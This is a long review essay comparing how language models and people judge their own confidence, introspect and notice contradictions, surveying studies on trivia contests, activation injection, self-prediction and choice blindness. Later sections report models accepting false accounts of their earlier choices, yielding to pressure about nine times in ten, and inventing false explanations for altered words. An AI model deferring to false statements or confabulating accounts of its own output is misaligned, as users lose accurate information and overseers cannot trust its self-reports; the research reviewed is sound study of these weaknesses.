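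For ChatGPT and Gemini, estimates made before a task were usually more accurate than estimates made after it. Xu and colleagues found a similar benefit from asking models how many of ten questions they could answer without having them answer any. They collected the answers separately. Averaged over the nine combinations of subject and level, ECE fell from 0.27 to 0.14 for Llama 3 70B, from 0.33 to 0.14 for Claude 3 Sonnet and from 0.23 to 0.13 for GPT-4o. (The paper's own averages appear to swap the figures for Claude and GPT-4o.)

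Some of this gain came from lower confidence overall, which improves calibration on hard questions but worsens it on easy ones. On college biology, where Llama and Claude got about nine in ten questions right, the new method raised Llama's expected calibration error from 0.01 to 0.17 and Claude's from 0.04 to 0.17. Only GPT-4o's confidence became clearly more sensitive to difficulty.

### Deciding when to answer in a contest

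Trivia contests test confidence through the decision of when to answer instead of a stated number. In the contests that Sung and colleagues ran, a moderator read out a series of clues that got easier, and a team could interrupt at any point to answer. A correct answer earned 10 points and a wrong one lost 5. The 93 matches involved 17 teams of experienced players and three models, GPT-4o, GPT-4 and Mistral-7B, and used 243 new questions.

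GPT-4 and GPT-4o interrupted with wrong answers much more often than the human teams did, especially early in a question. Players noticed this, and one said the models knew a lot but were "quite bad at gauging how well they knew something". When a question described the writer Alice Walker's trip to Eatonville to write about Zora Neale Hurston, GPT-4 answered "Zora Neale Hurston", while human players correctly answered "Alice Walker".

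To separate confidence from knowledge, Sung and colleagues had fifteen players guess after every clue and say whether they would interrupt the question to answer. On most questions, players were willing to interrupt more than half the time when their guess was right, while the models did so less than 45% of the time. The models were also typically more likely than the players to interrupt when wrong. Most players were less accurate than the best models for most of a question, but they still usually had a better balance of right to wrong interruptions.

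This is good evidence that people judged better than models when to answer these questions, but the questions were chosen to mislead models. The question writers could see the guesses of an older model, GPT-3.5, and had to keep it from answering correctly until at least the second-to-last sentence of each question. The researchers also encouraged clues that made it confidently wrong. People look overconfident on trick questions too, but these questions weren't designed to trick people.

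The models also interrupted whenever their token probability passed a threshold set by the researchers, rather than deciding for themselves. The researchers had chosen that threshold using older questions that weren't written to fool models, so it was probably too low for misleading ones. And a wrong answer doesn't necessarily show overconfidence. With 10 points to gain and 5 to lose, interrupting gains points on average whenever the chance of being right is above one third, and the risk that the other team will answer first is a further reason to interrupt.

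In every subject, GPT-4 had a worse ratio of right to wrong interruptions than people, and GPT-4o had a slightly better one.

Sung and colleagues also propose a calibration score for models. After each clue, it takes the model's confidence c as positive if its guess is right and negative if it is wrong, and gives more weight to clues that come before most human teams have answered correctly. If the guess has a probability p of being right, its expected contribution before weighting is

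pc − (1 − p)c = (2p − 1)c

The expected score is highest at 100% confidence when p, the probability that the answer is correct, is above one half, and at 0% when p is below it. A model with a 70% chance of being right would therefore score better on average by claiming certainty than by stating 70%, so this isn't a proper scoring rule. It makes more sense as a measure of whether a model should commit to an answer.

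### Confidence that follows an assigned role

Xu and colleagues also told models to answer as an expert, a layman or a randomly chosen person. The models stated higher confidence as experts and lower confidence as laymen, but their accuracy hardly changed. Llama and Claude also stated lower confidence when playing a woman than when playing a man, again with little change in accuracy. GPT-4o's confidence varied much less with gender. As in Ulmer and colleagues' experiments with social roles, stated confidence depended partly on the role the model was told to play.

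The researchers interpret the results for experts and laymen as overplacement and underplacement, but this is a stretch. A person who overplaces herself has wrong beliefs about other people's performance, whereas a model told to play a layman may state low confidence just because the role calls for it.

*Overconfidence in people and Large Language Models*, a study by Don Moore, one of the researchers behind LifeEval, should provide a more direct test. People and models guessed how others had answered survey questions, as in the television quiz Family Feud, and then estimated their own and others' performance, according to the study's page on the Social Science Prediction Platform. This lets Moore measure overestimation, overplacement and overprecision separately. The page gives no results and invites forecasts of the outcome until 30 November 2026.

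### What similar curves can show

Steyvers and Peters say that people and models both tend to be overconfident, that both can improve with training, and that recent models interpret phrases such as "likely" much as people do on average. They also say that people and models can tell their right answers from their wrong ones about equally well, but they cite Cash and colleagues for this, so it isn't independent support for that finding.

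Steyvers and Peters suspect that the underlying processes differ between people and language models. In people, confidence is thought to depend on a separate evaluation of the mental representation that led to the answer. They suggest that language models may not form such an evaluation unless a prompt asks for one. The experiments on Gemma give some reason to doubt this, because information that affected its stated confidence was already present before it was asked for a rating. Steyvers and Peters also report that models are worse than people at separating a speaker's beliefs from their own when interpreting uncertain statements.

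The hard-easy effect can't show whether the processes are alike in people and models. Michael and colleagues explain the effect in both by regression to the mean, treating confidence as a noisy signal of accuracy, but that explanation applies to almost any source of confidence. A program that printed "75%" after every answer would be overconfident by 25 points on a test where it got half the answers right, and underconfident by 20 points on one where it got 95% right. It would show a strong hard-easy effect without any information about its answers. Claude 3 Haiku came close to behaving like this program on LifeEval.

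Comparing people and models on individual questions is more informative, and Cash and colleagues did this for three of their tasks. On the sketches, the correlation between people's overconfidence and ChatGPT's was 0.91. On the university questions, the correlations between people and the four models ranged from 0.51 to 0.67, but on trivia none was above 0.11.

Even the 0.91 could arise without a shared process. People and ChatGPT mostly did badly on the same sketches, with a correlation of 0.87 between their accuracies. If neither's confidence falls enough as the sketches get harder, both will be most overconfident on the hardest ones, whatever their confidence is based on.

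## Whether a model's confidence reflects knowledge of itself or of the question

People and ChatGPT were overconfident about many of the same sketches, largely because the same sketches were hard for both. Two language models can be even more alike, since developers train them on much the same text. A model could therefore be well calibrated using only information about which questions are hard for language models in general, and none about itself. It would state high confidence about the capital of France and low confidence about a minor poet's birthday, and both would be about right.

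This distinction matters most when two models give different answers. Trusting the more confident model won't help a user choose between them if the models' confidence reflects only how hard the question is in general.

### Two conditions for introspection

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, argue that a model's report about itself must meet two conditions to count as introspection. One is privileged access, which means that the report depends on internal states in a way that nobody could work out from the input alone. A patient has privileged access to her own headache, but if she says she is probably getting flu because everyone in her office has it, she is using information that her doctor could use just as well.

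The other condition is second-order computation, which means the report must come from a representation that is about another of the model's representations. "I'm too tired to trust my arithmetic" expresses a thought about being tired, while a yawn only depends on how tired someone is. Singh and colleagues give the example of a rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever the activations exceed a certain size. Its reports could be reliable and would depend on internal states, but nothing in the rule represents those states as states of the system.

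A language model uses its activations for everything it does, including judging whether a film review is positive. Singh and colleagues therefore think that privileged access is necessary but not sufficient for introspection.

### Asking twenty models what they can answer

Moran and Whiting (2026), in *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition*, looked for self-knowledge specific to one model rather than common to models in general. They asked 20 models from seven developers whether they could answer questions from six benchmarks of 421 to 1,000 questions each, covering general knowledge, law, mathematics and scientific programming. The models replied yes or no, and the researchers separately tested whether they could answer.

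Moran and Whiting first checked whether the models agreed about which questions are hard. Counting matching replies would be misleading, because some models answer yes far more readily than others. Suppose two models rank 100 questions identically by difficulty, but one answers yes to the easiest 80 and the other to the easiest 40. They disagree on 40 questions, and the ordinary correlation between their replies is only 0.41. They therefore used the tetrachoric correlation, which would be 1 for these two models because it treats each yes or no as a hidden continuous judgment that falls above or below the model's own threshold.

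Moran and Whiting then used factor analysis, which looks for a few underlying quantities that could explain many correlations. On the general-knowledge questions, one factor accounted for about 55% of the variance in the hidden judgments. The models mostly judged the same questions to be difficult, but differed in how difficult a question had to be before they answered no. On mathematics and programming, the pattern was more complicated and the method's statistical assumptions did not hold, so they treat those results as exploratory.

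Agreement about difficulty doesn't rule out self-knowledge, because if the models succeed and fail on the same questions, accurate self-assessments should agree too. But the models' shared sense of difficulty was fairly crude. On the general-knowledge questions, the shared confidence factor correlated at 0.59 with the shared performance factor, and the correlation fell to 0.23 once the researchers left out questions on which nearly all the models agreed.

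Their main test compares models in pairs, checking whether a model that says it can answer a question does better on it than a model that says it can't. For every question, they subtracted model B's confidence from model A's (counting yes as 1 and no as 0) and B's result from A's. They then used Kendall's τ, a rank correlation that runs from −1 to 1, to measure how well the two lists of differences matched. It averaged just 0.037 on general knowledge and 0.025 on a set of olympiad-level mathematics problems.

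They estimated how large τ would have been if each model's self-assessments were independent of the other models' by shuffling the questions separately for each model, keeping its reply and result on each question together. This preserves how well each model's replies distinguish its successes from its failures, but removes any agreement between models about which questions are difficult. On every benchmark except one of the two mathematics sets, τ was higher in the shuffled data than in the real data, which suggests that most of the information in the models' self-assessments about their chances of success is common to all of them.

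Even the small τ that remained may not show self-knowledge, because differences in overall ability can produce it. For example, if one model always says no and always fails, the differences between it and a second model are just the second model's replies and results. τ will then be high if the second model can tell easy questions from hard ones. When Moran and Whiting compared only models of similar accuracy, the relationship disappeared everywhere except on that same mathematics set. They conclude that Claude's self-assessments describe Gemini's performance about as well as they describe Claude's.

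In a further test, they asked one model per benchmark (two for general knowledge) the same yes-or-no question 20 times and used its share of yes replies as its confidence. In six of seven cases, the average reply of all the models predicted the tested model's successes better than its own confidence did. For Claude 3 Haiku on general knowledge, the AUROC was 0.75 with the average and 0.62 with its own replies. This is weaker evidence than the pairwise test because averaging over many models cancels out their individual errors, so the average could outperform a model's self-assessment even if that model knew something about itself that the others didn't.

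### The mathematics exception

The exception was the set of competition mathematics problems, on which the more confident model tended to do better even when the two models were equally accurate overall. Nearly all of this effect came from pairs of one reasoning model and one non-reasoning model, where the median τ was 0.129. The reasoning models often solved the problem in their chain of thought and then reported whether they had succeeded.

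Moran and Whiting treat this as a confound because they define the ability they are looking for as assessing one's capabilities "without exercising those capabilities". That ability is reasonable to study, but the definition excludes much of what people ordinarily call knowing how sure to be. A student who is asked whether she can solve an equation may sensibly try it first. The cues that Koriat studied, such as how quickly an answer came, also arise only when someone tries to answer. In most of the experiments on stated confidence, the model gives its confidence after its answer or along with it. The study is therefore good evidence against one kind of self-knowledge, but much weaker evidence about confidence in an answer that the model has just worked out.

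The pairwise test also counts a model that is 95% sure and one that is 60% sure as equally confident if both answer yes. Moran and Whiting chose the yes-or-no format because models from different developers use percentages differently, but it could hide the small differences between models that they wanted to find. On three of the six benchmarks, a simple classifier predicted success better than the model's repeated yes-or-no answers, which is some evidence that the format loses information. The classifier used features of the question and of the model's reasoning about its chances, such as the number of hedging words.

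### Predicting one's own behaviour

Better evidence of privileged access comes from a task in which it doesn't matter whether the model's answers are true. In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) asked models to predict features of their own replies. For example, a model is shown the phrase "Near the summits of Mount" and has to give the second character of the word it would write next, without writing that word. If it would have written "Fuji", the right answer is "u".

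The researchers trained Llama 3.1 70B on examples of its own behaviour and trained GPT-4o on the same number of examples of Llama's behaviour. On new sets of questions, Llama predicted itself correctly 48.5% of the time, while GPT-4o, the more capable model, predicted Llama correctly 31.8% of the time. GPT-4o also predicted itself more accurately (49.4%) than Llama predicted it (36.6%). GPT-4o stopped improving at predicting Llama after about 10,000 examples, so more data didn't close the gap.

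Researchers also changed GPT-4o's behaviour by training it on 1,000 replies from Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Where its replies had changed, GPT-4o's predictions of its own behaviour matched the new behaviour 35.4% of the time and the old behaviour 21.7% of the time. The researchers had not trained it to predict the new behaviour, so it can't have been relying only on remembered facts about how it used to reply.

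However, the ability was narrow. Before the training, the models did little better than always guessing the most common reply. Even afterwards, they failed to predict features of longer outputs, such as the main character of a story they would write. GPT-4o was also slightly better than Llama at predicting whether Llama would change its answer after a user asked "Are you sure?", at 76.5% against 74.5%.

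Binder and colleagues suggest that the models simulate themselves. To predict the second letter of its answer, a model would work out internally that it would write "Fuji" and then pick the "u". A person can do much the same by imagining a menu to predict what she would order. But her identical twin might predict her order almost as well by choosing from the same imagined menu. Similarly, a model may be good at predicting itself only because no other model resembles it so closely.

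Song and colleagues' *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) controls for how similar two models' internal predictions are, which Binder and colleagues did not do. Jack Lindsey of Anthropic, reviewing this debate in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), reports that Song and colleagues found no advantage for a model predicting itself beyond that expected from this similarity. He accepts that models have privileged access to the concepts they have learned, but does not accept that this shows awareness of their own processing.

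Neither result directly shows whether a model knows when it is right. Llama can predict that it would write "Fuji" by simulating itself, but the simulation won't show whether "Fuji" is correct. Binder and colleagues mention a more relevant test, in which Kadavath and colleagues compared how well models predicted their own knowledge and each other's. The results were mixed but generally favoured self-prediction, which fits poorly with Moran and Whiting's finding. The models Kadavath and colleagues tested were about as capable as GPT-3, which dates from 2020.

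### Games that require a model to use its uncertainty

A model's choices can also reveal what it knows about itself. *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs* (Ackerman, 2025) adapts a method from research on animals, which can't describe their confidence but can decline a difficult trial. In its Delegate Game, a model either answers a question or passes it to a teammate whose earlier results it has seen. The team tries to get as many questions right as possible, so the model should hand over the questions it would probably get wrong.

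Many models did this to some extent. Ackerman measured the correlation between a model answering a question in the game and having got it right in an earlier test, controlling for visible features such as the question's topic and length. The correlation was never above 0.3. When he used the spread of the model's token probabilities instead of correctness, the correlation was close to 0.5 for the best model. Some models delegated too little even when the teammate had a perfect record, so a bias against delegating may have hidden some of their self-knowledge.

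These controls don't fully address the problem Moran and Whiting raise. For some models, Ackerman also controlled for each model's guess at how many college-educated people would know the answer, but a question can be easy for people and hard for language models. He didn't test whether another model's results or uncertainty would have predicted the decisions equally well.

Ackerman's Second Chance Game tests more directly whether a model can use information about itself. He showed the model a question from the earlier test without its earlier answer, told it that this answer was wrong and asked for a different one. To succeed, the model has to predict what it would have said and avoid it. Because a change in the prompt can itself change the answer, he also ran a comparison in which he told the model only that its answer had been lost. Some recent models changed their answers more often when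 told they had been wrong, though the effect was modest. A few seemed to be using strategies other than predicting their earlier answer, but none of the alternatives he tested could explain the results for OpenAI's GPT models.

### Inserting a concept into a model's activations

Lindsey used a more direct method, changing a model's internal state and asking whether it noticed. To get a pattern of activations for a word such as "dust", he recorded the activations when a model was about to respond to "Tell me about dust" and subtracted the average for other words. He then told the model that a researcher might inject a "thought", asked whether it detected one, and added the pattern to its activations while it answered.

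Claude Opus 4.1, released in August 2025, reported an injected thought and correctly named the concept in about 20% of trials at the best layer and strength. A trial counted as a success only if the report came before the model named the concept. In 100 trials without an injection, it never reported one.

The requirement to report the injection first matters because the injected pattern also makes a model more likely to mention dust. A model that wrote about dust and then remarked that this was odd could have learned of the injection by reading its own words. Lindsey also checked whether injected patterns make a model more likely to say yes in general, and found no increase in yes answers to unrelated questions that the model normally answers with no.

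In another experiment, he put a random word such as "bread" into Claude's reply and asked whether Claude had meant to say it. Claude usually called the word an accident. When he inserted the pattern for "bread" into the activations from before the reply, Claude was more likely to say it had meant the word, and it made up a reason why bread had come to mind. So Claude drew on its earlier internal state to decide whether it had meant the word.

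Lindsey's definition of introspective awareness requires a model to represent the fact that it is in a certain state before reporting that state, which is close to requiring second-order computation. He says his experiments give only indirect evidence that models meet this requirement. He also stresses that the models usually failed and that inserted concepts do not occur in ordinary use.

### A prompt that imitates the insertion

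Singh and colleagues accept that Lindsey's experiment involves privileged access, since the insertion into the model's activations doesn't appear in the text. But Lindsey compared trials with an insertion only with undisturbed trials, so a model that detected something unusual, without detecting that anyone had changed its activations, would have given the same answers.

They therefore added a "gaslight" condition, in which they left the activations alone but used a prompt telling the model that it was obsessed with a concept and must keep bringing it up. When models could choose only between an injected thought and no injection, they often mistook these prompts for injections. Google's Gemma 3 27B reported an injected thought in 11% of trials with a real injection, 48% of gaslight trials, and no ordinary trials.

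That isn't clearly a mistake, because something had pushed the model towards a concept and "injected thought" was the only answer that could report it. The fairer test also let the models answer that someone had manipulated the prompt, but they still did badly. In one version, Llama 3.1 70B correctly identified 40% of real insertions and mistook 38% for prompt manipulations. Singh and colleagues conclude that such reports may reflect a general sensitivity to anything irregular.

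Singh and colleagues' result weakens Lindsey's interpretation but doesn't settle whether it holds for Claude, whose activations they couldn't change. In the same version of the test, Llama called 55% of the gaslight trials ordinary, although the manipulation was written out in the prompt. A model that misses this may be bad at following the task, regardless of what it can detect internally. The insertions may also have differed. Singh and colleagues used the layer at which each model did best, which for Llama was layer 2 of 80, while Lindsey's insertions worked best about two-thirds of the way through Claude. A change so close to the input might well be harder to distinguish from a change in the text.

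Evidence is mixed on whether models can identify an inserted concept or only detect that something was inserted. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, found that large open models could detect an anomaly even when they couldn't reliably identify the concept, and that their wrong guesses tended to be common, concrete words. But Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Introspection*, found that a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model could partly identify which of nine concepts they had inserted. Its answers carried up to 1.05 bits of information about the concept, compared with about 3.2 for perfect identification. The researchers argue that this rules out generic noise. It does count against the model having only a vague sense that something is wrong. But the study was published before Singh and colleagues' work, and its result doesn't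 show whether the model could tell an insertion from a suggestive prompt.

A low rate of false alarms does not answer the objection either. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (Macar, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports no false alarms across a variety of prompts, but ordinary trials contain nothing irregular to detect.

Singh and colleagues also re-examined experiments in which models learned to predict labels that researchers had computed from the models' own activations. In one, the label depended on how strongly a model favored a fact, such as that Paris is the capital of France, over a contradictory claim in the prompt. A simple classifier did at least as well as the models when given only the representations of two names, such as "France" and "Rome", from before the model had processed them in context. Success on that task therefore didn't require privileged access, even though the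 labels were computed from the model's activations.

### Which disagreements are about definitions

When a model solves a problem before rating its chances of success, whether the rating shows self-knowledge is mostly a question of definition. Moran and Whiting exclude such cases, but the rating can still be informative about that model's own attempt. The same question arises with self-simulation, in which a model works out what it would answer and then reports a property of that answer. Binder and colleagues say that a model introspects if it correctly reports a fact about itself that a stronger model with the same training data would not report. Singh and colleagues agree that self-simulation can involve privileged access, but they also require second-order computation, which a model doesn't need to find the second letter of "Fuji".

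Better behavioural results alone can't settle the dispute about second-order computation. Singh and colleagues grant that a model might pass their three-option test using a simple detector. They want evidence from inside the model, for instance that a supposed sign of tampering responds to tampering and not just to unusually large activations, and that the model uses this sign to hedge or correct itself. They also acknowledge that philosophers disagree about what makes one state represent another. On one view, people know their own minds by the same kind of inference they use to understand others. If so, the strong standard might exclude much of human self-knowledge too.

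The dispute about individual self-knowledge is empirical. Researchers could repeat Moran and Whiting's pairwise test, asking models for percentages instead of yes or no, after they have answered. They could also add a control for similarity between models to Binder and colleagues' test and run it on questions about correctness. If a model's confidence then predicted its own results better than those of an equally accurate model, a user could rely on that confidence when choosing between the two models' answers, whether or not the model met the stricter standard for introspection.

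## Noticing contradictions among one's own answers

A quiz contestant can check her answers by comparing them with each other, without an answer key or any special insight into her own mind. If she has said that Canberra is larger than Hobart, Hobart larger than Darwin, and Darwin larger than Canberra, at least one answer is wrong.

A reasoner can be consistent, meaning that its answers seldom conflict. It can also spot contradictions in a text it is given, or notice without being asked that it has contradicted itself. For language models, there is a fair amount of evidence on consistency, less on spotting contradictions in a text, and very little on noticing their own. For people, there are good experiments on spotting contradictions while reading, but the best-known evidence on noticing one's own contradictions comes from experiments in which researchers secretly changed people's answers.

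### What a contradiction proves

Suppose a researcher asks 100 yes-or-no questions in two wordings each, and the two answers contradict each other in 20 of the 100 pairs. If the wordings really mean the same thing, one answer in each of those 20 pairs must be wrong, so at least 20 of the 200 answers, or 10%, are wrong. The true error rate could be as high as 90%, or 180 of the 200 answers, because both answers could be wrong in all 80 pairs that agree.

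Even if all 100 pairs agree, the error rate can be anything from 0 to 100%. Lin, Tao and colleagues (2025) found in *Existing LLMs Are Not Self-Consistent For Simple Tasks* that many models make mistakes when they compare the longitudes of American cities, which are negative numbers. A model that always compared them backwards would consistently describe a mirror image of the United States and get every east-west question wrong. Confidence estimates based on agreement among answers have the same weakness, because the answers can agree and still be wrong.

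Probabilities can also contradict each other. Say a forecaster gives a 60% chance that it will rain tomorrow and a 60% chance that it won't. If she trusts her numbers, she should be willing to pay $60 for a ticket that pays $100 if it rains, and $60 for a ticket that pays $100 if it doesn't. Someone who sells her both tickets collects $120 and pays out $100 whatever the weather, so she is certain to lose $20. Philosophers call such a set of bets a Dutch book.

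If a forecaster gives a 60% chance of rain and a 60% chance of no rain, her estimates must be off by at least 20 percentage points in total, because the true probabilities add up to 100%. Her squared errors are 0.16 and 0.36 whether or not it rains, so her average Brier score is 0.26 (lower is better). Fixing the contradiction by saying 50% to both would guarantee a slightly better score of 0.25. A forecaster who says 90% for rain and 10% against is consistent, but if it stays dry, her average score is 0.81.

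### How consistent models are

Lin and colleagues tested twelve models on simple comparisons. In one task, they gave a model two artworks, such as films or novels, from a list of 20 and asked whether the first came out before or after the second. They asked about every pair in both orders, for a total of 380 questions. For each answer, they drew an arrow from the supposedly earlier work to the later one. A loop in the arrows means that the model's answers contradict each other, as the contestant's did about the three cities.

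Their inconsistency score is the number of arrows that don't fit the best ordering they could find, divided by 190, the most that could ever need reversing. Finding the best possible ordering is computationally very hard, so they used an approximation, which may make the scores somewhat too high. On the artworks, DeepSeek-R1 scored 3.7%, GPT-4o 4.2% and OpenAI's reasoning model o4-mini 14.7%. GPT-4o's score corresponds to 8 of its 380 answers. Most of the smaller models did much worse, with scores of up to 64%.

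Some contradictions arose because a model recalled different dates for the same work at different times. In other cases, the model tended to answer "before", or discussed the two works in reverse order without flipping its conclusion. Knowing the dates doesn't prevent the last kind of error. When the researchers trained Llama-3-8B on the dates, the share it could recall rose from 15% to 80%, but its inconsistency score fell by only about one point.

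Consistency checks are especially attractive for forecasts, because it may take years to find out whether a forecast was right. Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, asked models from 2024 sets of logically related questions about future events, putting each question separately. They measured inconsistency by the profit that a trader could guarantee by betting against the answers, under standard rules for setting prices in a prediction market. For a probability f given to a claim and g given to its denial, this profit is

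V = −2 log(√(f(1 − g)) + √((1 − f)g))

This measure is zero when f and g add up to 1. It is about 0.04 for 60% and 60%, and about 0.01 for 50% and 60%, which the researchers set as the threshold for failing a check. OpenAI's o1-mini, an early reasoning model, failed this check on 58% of pairs based on questions from prediction markets and on 52% of pairs based on news articles. It failed about as often (56% and 53%) when the second question was only a rewording of the first. Much of the inconsistency may therefore come from its estimates shifting from one question to the next, rather than from any special difficulty with denials.

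Across the forecasters, those that were more consistent overall also tended to have better Brier scores, with correlations of 0.49 to 0.85 depending on the questions and the measure. Paleka and colleagues tested only a limited set of forecasters, and they point out that stronger models tend to be better at both. The checks also differed a lot in how informative they were. On the profit measure, the claim-and-denial check correlated with accuracy at 0.60 on the market questions but at −0.36 on the news questions. A check on conditional probabilities did best, at 0.92 and 0.71. It requires that

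P(A) × P(B given A) = P(A and B)

Part of the reason may be that the conditional check is harder to pass without knowing anything. A forecaster who answers 50% to every question passes seven of the ten checks, including the one on denials, but fails the conditional check because 50% of 50% is 25%, not 50%.

Paleka and colleagues also tried to make a forecaster more accurate by making it more consistent. Their system had GPT-4o-mini answer a question along with related ones, then replaced its answers with the consistent set that a trader would use to bet against them. The new forecasts were more consistent on the checks that the system targeted, but they weren't reliably more consistent on other checks or reliably more accurate. We would expect this if the guaranteed gain is usually as small as in the rain example.

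### Spotting a contradiction in a text

People often miss contradictions even when they are looking for them. Glenberg, Wilkinson and Epstein (1982), in *The illusion of knowing*, gave 94 students three short texts each and told them to search for contradictions. In two of the three texts, the last two sentences contradicted each other. For example, a text about the Black Death said that landlords were left with far fewer serfs, and then that the number of serfs had increased. After each text, the students rated their understanding of it from 1 to 4.

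| Text | How the last sentence presents the contradiction | Missed it | Missed it and rated understanding 3 or 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One paragraph | As something already established | 11% | 6% |
| One paragraph | As new information | 32% | 15% |
| Three paragraphs | As something already established | 36% | 23% |
| Three paragraphs | As new information | 62% | 51% |

Students' ratings of their own understanding were a poor guide to whether they had missed the contradiction. They gave a 3 or 4 in 68% of the cases in which they missed it and 80% of the cases in which they found it. Students who read three paragraphs reported a contradiction in the last two sentences of a consistent text slightly more often than the others did (19% against 15%), so they weren't simply more reluctant to report one.

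Glenberg and colleagues suggest that readers check a statement against what they have read when its wording implies that they already know it, but simply add it to the rest when it is worded as new information. They also suggest that readers assume they understand until they notice a problem, so a reader who misses a contradiction would feel confident without having checked. In two earlier pilot studies, readers weren't told to look for contradictions, and 92% and 95% of them were confident that they understood a passage that conflicted with the rest of the text. That conflict was harder to see because the passage contradicted something the text only implied.

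Poor memory or weak logic can't fully explain why people miss contradictions. In the study *Realizing That You Don't Understand*, even 12-year-olds judged many inconsistent essays comprehensible, although they remembered the information well and could draw the necessary inferences. Some readers also seem to repair the text without realising it. In the experiments in *Failures to Detect Contradictions in a Text*, people who missed a contradiction often later recalled only one of the two statements, recalled neither, or explained the conflict away.

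In a comparable task, Lin and colleagues gave models contradictory statements about the relative positions of fictional places and asked for the direction from one place to another. They told the models to answer "INCONSISTENT" if the information conflicted. Over 380 trials, GPT-4o gave that answer 15% of the time, DeepSeek-R1 58% and o4-mini 99%.

GPT-4o was much worse than o4-mini at spotting contradictions, although it was more consistent on the artworks. Much of its failure probably came from difficulty with the underlying task. Even when the chain of positions was consistent, GPT-4o got more than 70% of the comparisons wrong, while o4-mini got at most about 3% wrong. A model that can't work out where the places are can't detect that their positions conflict. The results also don't include a false-alarm rate, and a model that answered "INCONSISTENT" every time would have scored 100%.

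In *The Logic Chain Breaking Point*, Islam, Ameen and Hamid (2026) tested sixteen open models on chains of rules of the form "if A, then B". Most of the models could follow a chain of 128 rules with few or no errors. For the contradiction test, the researchers used a chain of only five rules, leading from A to F, and added the statements that A is true and that C is false. These premises conflict, because the rules imply that C is true if A is. When asked whether F was true, the seven models that answer without extended reasoning almost always replied "True". The nine reasoning models gave the answer that the researchers wanted, "Indeterminate", in 7.5% to 72.5% of trials.

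But the prompt never told the models what to answer if the premises conflicted. "True" is defensible, since in classical logic contradictory premises imply every statement. The prompt also allowed only three answers, none of which was "these premises contradict each other", so a model could have noticed the conflict and still answered "True". The test therefore shows how the models respond to contradictory premises better than it shows whether they notice the contradiction. The models were also fairly small, with at most 27 billion parameters, so the results may not apply to the leading models of 2026.

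### Noticing a conflict with one's own earlier answer

The artwork comparisons can't show whether a model would notice its own contradictions, because each prompt contains one pair and none of the model's other answers. A direct test would put all the comparisons in one conversation and record whether the model remarks on a loop. The most similar experiments instead change or misreport someone's earlier answer and check for an objection.

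*Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome* (Johansson, Hall and colleagues, 2005) tested whether people notice when they are asked to explain a choice they didn't make. The experimenter showed 120 participants 15 pairs of photographs of faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. On some trials, he then handed them the photograph they had chosen and asked for their reasons. On three of these trials, he used sleight of hand to give them the other photograph instead. Participants noticed at once in only 46 of 354 such trials, or 13%. They detected at most 26% of the swaps even when remarks in an interview afterwards were counted. They noticed no more often when the two faces looked quite different.

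Most of them explained a choice they hadn't made. Some gave reasons that fitted only the face they had rejected, such as praising dark hair after choosing a blonde woman. Others gave reasons that fitted only their original choice, so some trace of it remained. Independent raters found these explanations as confident, detailed and emotional as explanations of real choices. The researchers call the effect choice blindness. Futility Closet's blog post about the study, *Choice Blindness* (2021), reports that 84% of participants said afterwards that they would have noticed such a switch.

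Choosing between two strangers' faces matters little, so people may have had little reason to remember their choice. People notice more changes to their answers when the subject is closer to their convictions. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) reports that participants in an earlier study of moral and political attitudes detected a third to a half of the changes as they happened.

In Wu's own experiment, fifty people read pairs of chatbot replies and picked the better one in each, as human raters do when developers collect ratings for post-training language models. When Wu then showed them the rejected reply as the one they had chosen and asked them to justify the choice, they objected in only 9% of 200 trials. But nine participants who never objected during the task described the switch in a questionnaire at the end, so silence doesn't always mean that someone missed it.

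Wu also tested fifteen models. Each picked a reply and gave its reasons, and was then told something like "Great, so you preferred Response A" when it had picked B. Nine models accepted the false statement in at most 1.5% of trials, and the other six did so in 4% to 33%. These rates look much better than the human ones, but the models had their original answer and reasons in front of them, while the people had to rely on memory.

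When the models' first reply contained only the letter of their choice, without reasons, DeepSeek-R1 went along with the false account in 51.7% of trials instead of 1.5%. Three other models also went along with it significantly more often, while six still almost always objected. Wu concludes that some models detect the switch only by matching it against their earlier text. Some models may also have deferred to false accounts that they could have recognised as false. When Wu described the models' choices correctly but pressed them to change their minds, they typically gave in about nine times out of ten.

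*Sleight of Word Benchmark* (Cetoli, 2026) tested whether models notice changes to their own answers without being asked. While each of 19 open models answered simple factual questions, software replaced every "the" the model wrote with an unrelated word, such as "scarf", and the model had to continue from the altered text. A panel of three other language models judged that between 1% and 46% of replies, depending on the model, remarked that a word was out of place. At most 1.3% stated that a word had been substituted. Asked for the capital of Australia, one of Google's Gemma models began with "Canoeberra is canoeberra" after the software inserted "canoe", then corrected itself to "Canberra".

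The models' next tokens became less predictable after the substitutions in all 19 cases, even in models that hardly ever commented on them. Cetoli describes this as a gap between what a model registers and what it reports. But an odd word makes the following text harder to predict for any system that predicts text, so the change needn't mean the model detected an error. An inserted word also differs from a contradiction, in which each answer may look normal on its own.

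When the models did comment, they usually gave a false explanation. One called the odd word a typo in the user's question, and another apologised and said what it had meant to write instead. Like Johansson's participants, they explained something they hadn't done as if it were their own doing or an ordinary mistake.

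## Finding mistakes in one's own reasoning

Someone can be wrong without contradicting herself, and then she can find the mistake only by checking her reasoning. A flawed argument is harder to catch than a typing error. A typist who hits the wrong key often knows it at once, because she felt her finger land on a key she didn't mean to press. But a flawed argument usually comes out as its author intended. She chose each step because it looked right, and it will probably look right again when she rereads it.

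### People judging their own arguments as someone else's

*The Selective Laziness of Reasoning* (Trouche, Johansson and colleagues, 2015) tested whether people judge their own arguments more critically when they think someone else wrote them. The study adapted the choice-blindness method that Johansson had earlier used with photographs of faces.

In the first experiment, 237 people in the United States solved five short logic problems online, each with five possible answers, and explained their choices. They then saw each problem again, with a reminder of their own answer and an answer and argument supposedly from another participant, and could change their minds. On the fourth problem, the researchers presented the participant's real answer and argument as the other person's, and the reminder showed an answer she hadn't given. This was the correct answer if she had been wrong, and the most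 common wrong answer if she had been right.

Afterwards, 53% said they had noticed a change. The researchers left all of them out of the main analysis, although only a third could identify the problem. Of the others, 56% rejected the argument they had written a few minutes earlier. As a group, the others rejected 66% of their arguments for wrong answers and 41% of those for right ones.

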